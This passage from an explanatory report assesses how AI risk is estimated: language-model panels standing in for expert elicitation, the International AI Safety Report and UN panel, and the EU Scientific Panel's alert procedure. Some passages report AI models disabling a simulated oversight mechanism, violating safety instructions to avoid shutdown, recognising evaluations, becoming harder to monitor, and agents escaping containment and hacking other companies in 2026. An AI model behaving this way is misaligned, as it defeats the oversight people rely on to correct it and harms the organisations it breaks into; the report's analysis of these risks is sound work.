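The researchers then repeated the human studies with panels of language models. On the Cybench workshop's questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. The Claude panel gave higher estimates than either human group. For a task called Unbreakable, both language model panels gave estimates of 51% to 61%, compared with 30% to 39% from the humans. Some of the humans had suspected that this task took people a long time because it was tedious rather than difficult, and the language models may have relied too much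 on the recorded time.

In the ransomware study, the language models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human medians. The estimates of how many attacks there would be were sometimes very different. These are the median answers for the most capable AI in the study:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
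| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts each year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Using the Claude panel instead of the GPT panel would multiply the estimated number of attacks by almost nineteen, before accounting for any difference in the chance of success or the damage. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

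Another gap came from an ambiguous question. The worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid and a payment rate of 30%. Panelists then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each language model panel, four of the five copies multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. That was a reasonable reading, but the intended figure was the average ransom when a victim pays. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy started within 6% of $550,000.

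The second round made the original mistake worse in the Claude panel. One copy had started from the intended figure and estimated $575,000. After reading in the summary that the others were much lower, it reduced its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. Human panels can lose a correct minority view in the same way, which is a good reason to publish both the first-round and final estimates.

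Lorenz and Fritz tested the method outside cybersecurity by having language model panels repeat a 2019 study in which 22 experts used Cooke's method to estimate sea level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, the panels estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two language model panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

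The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 observations from after 2018, which the original experts could not have seen. Its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, and the one for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. This shows that a panel of language models can quickly revise its estimates when given new evidence, but not that it weighs the evidence correctly. The observations covered only a few years and were close to the earlier trend, which seems a weak reason to cut an estimate for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is correct.

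### Do faster answers solve the time problem?

Repeating the ransomware study took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude, but the language models reused the scenario, baseline figures and worksheets that SaferAI and its reviewers had already prepared. For a new hazard, someone would have to produce all of these first. The method works best for updating an existing risk model when a new AI system or new evidence appears. It could then help a developer that has to decide within days whether to release a model, for which a Delphi study may be too slow.

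It is also unclear whether the quick answers are accurate. In the successful test, the panel predicted benchmark scores, which is much easier than predicting harm. The panel could see how similar agents had done on the same benchmark, but no such results exist for attacks that use unreleased AI models. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest errors occurred when the hidden agent had beaten every agent the panel could see. A panel on new AI hazards will often have to judge a model that is more capable than any it has data on.

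Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can directly check the quantities that matter. They argue that a reliable estimator should at least predict similar things that can be checked, and should respond sensibly to evidence. A method that failed these tests would be unusable, while one that passed would be worth trying, though its estimates of harm could still be inaccurate.

The panellists may also share the same errors. In the ransomware study, copies of the same language model with different specialist roles initially differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points, falling to 0.5 after they saw the summary. Different language models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five copies of one language model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round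 spread and from differences between language models. This is better than relying on the final spread, but even different models may share a mistake because companies train them on much of the same public text.

These errors have no simple correction either. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than its human panel did, but Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a much higher number of attacks.

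A language model's agreement with human experts would be strong evidence of its accuracy only if the experts were well calibrated on such questions, and nobody knows whether they are. In the Cybench workshop, Groups A and B can't both have been right, so GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate. The biology panel was wrong about when AI would match top virologists, and a language model that agreed with it would have been just as wrong. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement only as supporting evidence, and point out that disagreement doesn't disqualify a language model, since experts are fallible too.

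For now, language models seem most useful for preparing and extending the work of human panels. Organisers could put a question to several models before sending it to experts, and reword it if the answers suggest it can be read in two ways. They could also score models on hundreds of seed questions, far more than human experts would be willing to answer, as long as the answers became known only after the models' training. In the ransomware study, the researchers could more easily notice that something was wrong because they had human estimates to compare with the models' answers, a check that a panel made up only of language models would lack.

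### Combining and checking risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Four of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so it isn't an independent assessment, but it is frank about the methods' weaknesses. Some participants worried about replacing experts with language models, while many wanted to test the idea because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity.

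The paper raises a problem of circularity, since the language models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. As models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where language models forecast just as well. Jackson and colleagues recommend research on combining human panels with language models, with people overseeing the automated estimates.

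They expect the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate science does. These might give different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. That is enough for many decisions, but not for a regulator that wants to ban AI models above a certain level of risk.

For such a regulator, incomplete coverage is a serious weakness. Nine scenarios leave out many possible attacks, so participants thought that current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the nine scenarios are not too high. Adding more detail may not help, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, while one with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current models set these correlations to zero. Participants saw a case for using simpler models that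 aim for the right order of magnitude when data are poor.

Jackson and colleagues describe checking and updating as among the least developed parts of the field. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the result changes. This shows where better evidence would help most, but not whether the risk model is accurate.

Risk estimates still have a better chance of being tested in cybersecurity than in biology. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each attacker will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and that companies that track attacks should be able to see the increase. Murray and colleagues also want to register predictions before the results of uplift studies are known. If ransomware attacks don't increase as predicted, that would be good evidence against the model. The cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because AI models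 and criminals' methods are changing at the same time. As more attackers use AI, analysts will also find it harder to estimate what attackers would do without it.

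## The international scientific reports on AI

Unlike SaferAI's experts, two international panels review the existing research on AI and tell governments what it shows. One produces the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa.

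### Who controls the text

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for the Safety Report, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead it. Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The widely quoted figure of more than 100 experts also includes senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel with members from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

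Subject specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then review a full draft, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate". In 2026 the company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report assesses. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* sets out the rules for the first edition, under which the advisers only advise and the chair makes the final decision. Bengio kept ultimate responsibility for the second edition.

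A chair who has the final say can publish on time even if countries disagree. But governments that only nominated a reviewer have not agreed to anything in the text, so they can ignore it without contradicting themselves.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. A selection process considered more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. (It calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".)

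The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an Advisory Council change the wording by a two-thirds vote and approve the final report by the same majority if it failed to reach consensus. It also provided for notes of dissenting opinions, which would have let officials distinguish claims that everyone accepted from those that several members had opposed.

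Neither AI panel needs governments to approve its text, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which takes a long time but makes it hard for governments to disown the result.

### What "likely" means

The IPCC uses two separate scales for uncertainty. Its likelihood scale gives each phrase a range of probabilities:

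| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale runs from very low to very high confidence, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. The same probability can be given with different levels of confidence. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone who gives 50% to a new kind of cyberattack because they have no idea either way should report low confidence. More research could completely change the cyberattack estimate but won't change the one for the coin.

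A published scale also lets outsiders check forecasts expressed in words. If a panel calls twenty independent events "likely", at least 13 or so should happen. If only eight do, the panel was overconfident.

But many readers don't interpret the phrases as the IPCC intends. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when people could consult the IPCC's guidelines. They also varied with people's views on climate change.

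Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. When the researchers printed the range beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between phrases. A panel should therefore put the numbers in the sentence itself, since a definition at the front of the report helps readers much less.

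In the Safety Report's chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They think its contribution to the theft of data and passwords is limited and probably secondary to other causes. Their ranking is clear, and they give reasons, such as several sources having caught attackers using AI. But they put no probability beside "very likely" or "likely", so one reader could take "likely" to mean 55% and another 85%, and both would think they had understood.

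The Safety Report also contains four scenarios for 2030, which its writers included in collaboration with the OECD:

- progress stalls, and AI handles tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable
- progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant
- progress continues, and AI does many professional tasks that take people a month
- progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at mental work

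The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. Together they cover nearly everything that could happen, so no outcome in 2030 could prove the set wrong. A planner could use them to test whether a policy works in each case, but would need another source for the odds.

The UN panel expresses uncertainty mostly through words such as "may" and "could". It also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and on the whole economy, and the malicious use of biology. The list in effect sorts subjects into two levels of confidence, which is crude but still useful.

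### Three hazards in both reports

The two reports cover several of the same hazards, five months apart. Neither gives a probability for any of these three:

| Hazard | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI automates parts of attacks, but nobody has reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish | AI agents "dramatically expand the range of possible attacks" on critical infrastructure |
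| Biological weapons | AI matches or beats experts on many knowledge tests, but its effect on the actual risk is very uncertain | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities, and experts disagree about future ones | The risk "grows significantly" as people let AI systems act more independently |

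The Safety Report's statement about cyberattacks is the easiest to check, because one well-documented case would make it out of date. The closest case in the report is an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at critical points. But the statement describes the past, so a later autonomous attack would not prove it wrong. To be a forecast, the statement would need to include something like "and we think there is a 30% chance of one by the end of 2026".

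The UN panel had newer evidence and used more numbers. For example, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model and others, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, although its own figures imply that the rate became 14 to 21 times as high. Readers can catch this error only because the panel printed the underlying numbers. The fixes don't show that attacks on infrastructure increased, because it was defenders who used the model. To score the panel's broader warning, readers would need to know which attacks to count and by what date.

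The UN panel uses stronger wording on biological weapons than Bengio and colleagues do in the Safety Report. The panel writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs. The Safety Report describes one study in which AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. A laboratory trial of 153 novices, published too late for the Safety Report, found no advantage from AI on its main measure. The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit, so it doesn't refute the UN panel, but it gives little support to the claim that the expertise needed is falling steadily. A series of such trials could test that claim. If the panel had said what share of novices it expected to succeed in the next trial, readers could have checked its prediction within a year or two.

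Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or losses. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. In one experiment they cite, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". Bengio and colleagues add that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught when they try such things. The UN panel's executive summary reports only that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A minister who reads only the summary will probably be more worried than one who reads the Safety Report.

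At the launch of the UN report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Shein called this a "startling conclusion", but Bengio's statement is true whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 50%, and no later event could refute it. The verdict that tests "could not rule out" a model helping novices has the same weakness.

The predictions in the Safety Report that are easiest to check come from outside forecasters, who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% on a set of FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The UN panel puts the best FrontierMath score in 2026 at 88%, though the test has several levels and the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems. Because the forecasters named a test, a score and a date, readers could quickly see that they had been too cautious.

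Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. Besides Bengio, the people who worked on both include Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, UN panel members who were senior advisers on the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its account of AI systems that diverge from human goals. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should check the original studies before treating it as independently confirmed.

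### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe the evidence dilemma, in which a government may lock in a mistake if it acts early or act too late if it waits for proof. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in the science and partly to companies keeping much of the evidence to themselves, such as what data they trained a model on and what went wrong during development. The United Nations panel adds that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A government that waits for more evidence may therefore depend on the companies it would regulate to provide it.

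*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce evidence. According to the Safety Report, studies have not found that labelling content as AI-generated makes it less manipulative, and strict limits on AI that finds software flaws could stop defenders from repairing them. A government that adopted either measure on intuition could spend money and political effort without making anyone safer, and might then find it harder to win support for a better one.

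Earlier the same year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that reveal evidence, such as requirements that companies document and report what they find. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and Bommasani and Casper both worked on the 2026 Safety Report. The main remaining dispute is how much governments should do about a suspected danger while they are still collecting evidence.

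The answer depends heavily on how easily a government can reverse its decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that a suspected danger is real. If it is real, going without the safeguard costs $15 billion a year. Research will show after one year whether the danger is real, and the government is planning ten years ahead.

| Policy | Expected cost in the first year | Expected cost in the next nine years | Total |
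|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then act only if the danger is real | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Act now, and drop the safeguard if the danger is not real | $1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Act now, with a law that nobody can repeal | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |

With these invented figures, acting now is the best option if the law can expire and the worst if it can't. People who warn against acting too early are often thinking of the third row, while people who warn against waiting are thinking of the second. A law with an expiry date would partly answer both objections.

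The example generously assumes that a year of waiting settles the question and that someone has supplied the 10% probability. Waiting might help a lot with fraud or software flaws, but decades without an AI-assisted epidemic would hardly distinguish a 0.3% annual risk from a 1.5% one. When waiting can't produce the evidence, demanding proof amounts to deciding not to act. The probability matters too, because at 5% waiting would be cheaper than acting now ($1.2 billion against $1.45 billion). Both reports explain the dilemma well, but neither gives officials the number they most need to resolve it, which is such a probability for the three hazards above.

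UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments to act, telling them "do not wait". This was political advice. The panel, whose mandate is to describe the science, was more restrained and called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

### How quickly the reports go out of date

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to the idea | November 2023 | September 2024 |
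| Formal creation | November 2023 | August 2025 |
| First publication | Interim report, May 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| First full report | January 2025 | Due in 2027 |
| Newest evidence in the 2026 report | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Publication of the 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |

The interim version of the Safety Report took about six months to produce, and the full version took fifteen. The UN panel took longer to set up. World leaders promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025 after negotiations between governments, according to Onmanorama (2026). Once in place, its members finished their preliminary report in less than five months.

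Both 2026 reports were published only about two months after their newest evidence, which is fast for documents with so many contributors. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the gap before the Safety Report came out, and Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos nine weeks after the report's publication. Within a few weeks of testing, new models had found many unknown software flaws. Human reviewers had missed several of them for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known software flaws, new models scored 83%, compared with 67% for the previous generation and 23% for the best models a year earlier.

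The Safety Report's figures on longer tasks became outdated just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that pace, AI would have taken a year and a half to reach the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos, but METR published that result only about five months after the latest evidence covered in the report.

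The longer delay is between editions. If the third Safety Report appears in February 2027, someone reading the second in January 2027 will be relying on evidence that is 14 months old. The UN panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At those rates, that length would grow between fourfold and elevenfold in 14 months.

Both bodies have tried to fill the gap with shorter publications. The Safety Report's team issued a "Key Update" in October 2025. The encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report* says it covers advances in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and new evidence that AI is hard to monitor and control. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. Updates like these would be most useful if they listed the statements in the main report that no longer hold. An official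 whose policy assumes that AI cannot yet do something needs to know when it can, and may not have time to compare two documents.

The UN panel plans to publish thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arise. The subjects it names include the environment, child safety, how well governance measures work, and the use of AI in space, courts and financial markets. The list does not include cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of control, although new models change the evidence on these fastest. The panel says the list is not complete, so it could add them.

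### Disputes over the panels' standing

The General Assembly approved the UN panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States was also not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. But many people at American universities and companies worked on that report, and two of the UN panel's 40 members are American.

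The panel answers the charge of overreach by saying that it has a scientific mandate and no power to regulate. It describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Most of the preliminary report fits that description, but some passages come close to advice. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but a UN panel that recommends a larger role for the UN gives its critics an easy argument. The panel could have avoided this by setting out the alternatives with their advantages and drawbacks.

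American opposition matters partly because of where companies build AI. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Each has two members on the panel, as does Germany, and no country has more. Critics can fairly ask whether the panel has enough members with first-hand knowledge of the most advanced models, though nationality is a poor guide to this. Hoda Heidari, for example, is listed under Iran but represents no government and works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

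A panel drawn mainly from the two leading countries would also miss some hazards. The UN panel points out that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and describes a translation system that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Specialists who test models mainly in English would be less likely to find such errors.

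People also disagree about what the panels should study. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Anyone who thinks governments already give too little attention to present harms could object. Bengio and colleagues answer that uncertainty is greatest for the newest risks, and that the UN panel will cover the broader effects.

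The division of labour is sensible, but it has drawbacks on each side. The UN panel covers topics from crop forecasts to deepfakes, and devotes only a few sentences to biological weapons, which get a full section in the Safety Report. The General Assembly also barred the panel from military matters, so it treats malicious uses of biology and chemistry as outside its mandate where they concern the military, and offers little help to a government worried about another state's weapons programme.

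Neither panel can make a company share unpublished test results, and unlike the European Union's panel, neither has a formal power to alert a regulator to a dangerous model. Their influence depends on whether governments trust their reading of the evidence. They could earn more trust by attaching probabilities to their main claims and reporting in each new edition how earlier claims turned out.

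## The European Union's panel and its power to issue alerts

If members of the European Union's Scientific Panel suspect that an AI model is dangerous, they can send the regulator a formal warning, called a qualified alert, and the regulator has two weeks to decide what to do. The panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It concentrates on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The regulator for these models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

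### Sixty experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel can have up to 60 members, the number the European Commission (2025) chose in its call for applications. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel recommends them by majority vote. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

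The panel should include one to three nationals from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Together, these countries must supply at least four fifths of the members. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, writes that national governments pressed the Commission to include these quotas. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. The rules allow the Commission to pass over a country with no suitable applicant.

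Every EU country got a member on the panel. According to the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members come from the countries with quotas, one more than the minimum. The guarantee of one member per country covers at most 30 seats, so the Commission had much more freedom in filling the rest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the panel's rules |
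| 16 June to 14 September 2025 | Experts apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the 60 members |
| By 31 July 2026 | The panel holds its first meeting |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models |
| 9 October 2026 | The panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 23 November 2026 | The panel holds its second regular meeting, the first in person |

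The Commission took eight and a half months after the deadline to choose the members. That would be far too slow for a panel formed to respond to a particular new model, but a standing panel's members need to be chosen only once every two years or so.

### How the panel issues an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the legal text on alerts, and the implementing regulation adds the procedure. An alert goes through six steps:

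1. **Suspicion.** The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. **Drafting.** Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative.
3. **Evidence.** They can use public information or ask the AI Office to obtain documents from the developer. If at least three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat to arrange one.
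4. **Vote.** A simple majority of the members must approve the alert, which means 31 when all 60 seats are full.
5. **Contents.** The alert must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant.
6. **Response.** Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must either decide to take action or close the alert. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

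The second ground for suspicion is that a model meets the conditions that give its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model meets these conditions if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

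Getting documents from a developer is harder than drafting an alert. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, must make the request with the backing of a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. Members who start an alert on their own initiative apparently cannot make such a request until one of them is appointed rapporteur.

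If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and up to two other contributors may see the documents. An alert that needs 31 votes would therefore need votes from at least 28 members who had not seen them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but those members would have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence.

An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act against the developer. The Commission may request information, test the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report, it can also restrict or withdraw a model if it has a serious and well-founded suspicion of systemic risk. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

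### Counting the days

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI agent has escaped from its developer's test environment and broken into the networks of two European hospitals. Three panel members decide to prepare an alert. They could rely on the newspaper report and the hospitals' statements, or try to get the developer's records first. The regulation sets only the AI Office's two-week deadlines, so the other times in this table are assumptions.

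| Step | Using public evidence | Getting the developer's records first |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper report appears | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Twenty members back a request for records | | Day 5 |
| The AI Office approves the request (two-week limit) | | Day 19 |
| The developer supplies the records | | Day 33 |
| The three members finish the alert | Day 5 | Day 40 |
| At least 31 members approve it | Day 12 | Day 47 |
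| The AI Office decides whether to act (two-week limit) | **Day 26** | **Day 61** |

The AI Office can also ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies, and the two weeks start from that reply. If the AI Office asked a question eight days after receiving the alert and the panel took five days to answer, either route would take 13 days longer. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can ask.

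The decision on day 26 would only start an investigation. If the AI Office first sent the developer questions and allowed two weeks for answers, it would receive them on day 40. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

This is quick for a public authority, but too slow when a company plans to release a model within days of finishing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its tests of Mythos's cyberattack abilities within six days. The institute relies on companies' goodwill, whereas the AI Act covers a model's whole life, including pre-training (the first main phase of training), and gives the AI Office a legal basis to seek some oversight. The panel could therefore save time by raising a suspicion while a model is still in development, if it knew enough about the model.

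The panel's rules of procedure could shorten the vote by allowing a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. That would help in an emergency, but it would be less clear that a majority of experts had considered the evidence.

### The October meeting and the absence of an alert

In summer 2026, AI agents got out of control and broke into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports had described one of the break-ins by 1 August. Almost ten weeks later, on 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed loss-of-control incidents, monitorability (how well people can check what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI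 systems.

The panel then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

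The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by 25 November 2026. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November doesn't mention one, and neither do the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) and *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, although the panel's chair spoke at both meetings. The panel has probably not sent one, but alerts are not among the documents the secretariat must publish. If the panel had sent one and the AI Office had closed it, the public might not know.

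The AI Office was already investigating the incidents, so an alert would have added little. The lack of one therefore doesn't mean that the panel thinks the models are safe. Alerts matter more when the AI Office has missed a danger or is reluctant to act, because they force it to make a decision.

### An alert without a probability

Article 90 sets no minimum likelihood or size for a suspected harm. A low standard makes sense, because an alert leads to an investigation, not a ban. Suppose investigating an alert costs €200,000 in officials' time, and discovering a real danger early saves €20 million. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real danger is above 1%. Experts can agree that a risk is above 1% much faster than they can agree on whether it is 3% or 30%.

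The panel's members may apply different standards when they vote on an alert. One may vote in favor if there is a 1% chance of serious harm, while another may wait until harm looks more likely than not. If an alert passes by 31 votes to 29, the AI Office can't tell whether the members disagreed about the danger or about what counts as reason to suspect it. According to tportal, the unit that oversees the most advanced models had only 37 officials in August. If it received two alerts in the same week, it could learn little from the votes about which to investigate first.

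Alerts on the second ground are easier to check. If the panel suspects that a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the developer's records should show whether the panel was right. After a dozen such alerts, outsiders could see how often its suspicions were correct. A suspicion of "concrete identifiable risk" can't be checked in the same way, especially if the developer fixes the problem before anyone gets hurt.

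The panel could solve much of this without a change in the law, since it may add any relevant information to an alert and adopt its own more detailed procedures. When members vote, each could give a probability that a stated harm will occur within a year, and the alert could report the median and the spread. They could also predict an outcome that will be known sooner, such as whether the AI Office's tests will confirm that the model has the suspected ability. This would take each member a few minutes, and over several alerts their predictions would show whose judgement was most accurate. Members who voted against an alert should answer too, so that their judgement can be compared with the majority's.

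### Independence, time and information

Members can't work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family members. The secretariat publishes these declarations. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss those who break the rules.

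The rules leave room for judgement about lesser ties. Zenner points out that many of the best AI researchers have research grants from companies or contracts to test those companies' models. He thinks this is acceptable if enough other members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. That is reasonable for general advice, but it would be better if nobody with a financial link to a company helped draft an alert about its models or a direct competitor's.

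The panel has less protection from the Commission's influence. The Commission chooses the members, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat and decides whether to request documents and what to do with alerts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. He was still on the panel's published list in November. This arrangement may help the panel and the AI Office work together, but he should probably not vote on alerts that the office will assess.

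The members' right to prepare alerts without permission is the main safeguard against this influence, but the pay rules weaken it. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who spend a week on their own alert do so unpaid. Most members also have jobs at universities. Zenner wanted younger members who would have time for the work. Paying members for any alert that the panel adopts would cost very little and make this right easier to use.

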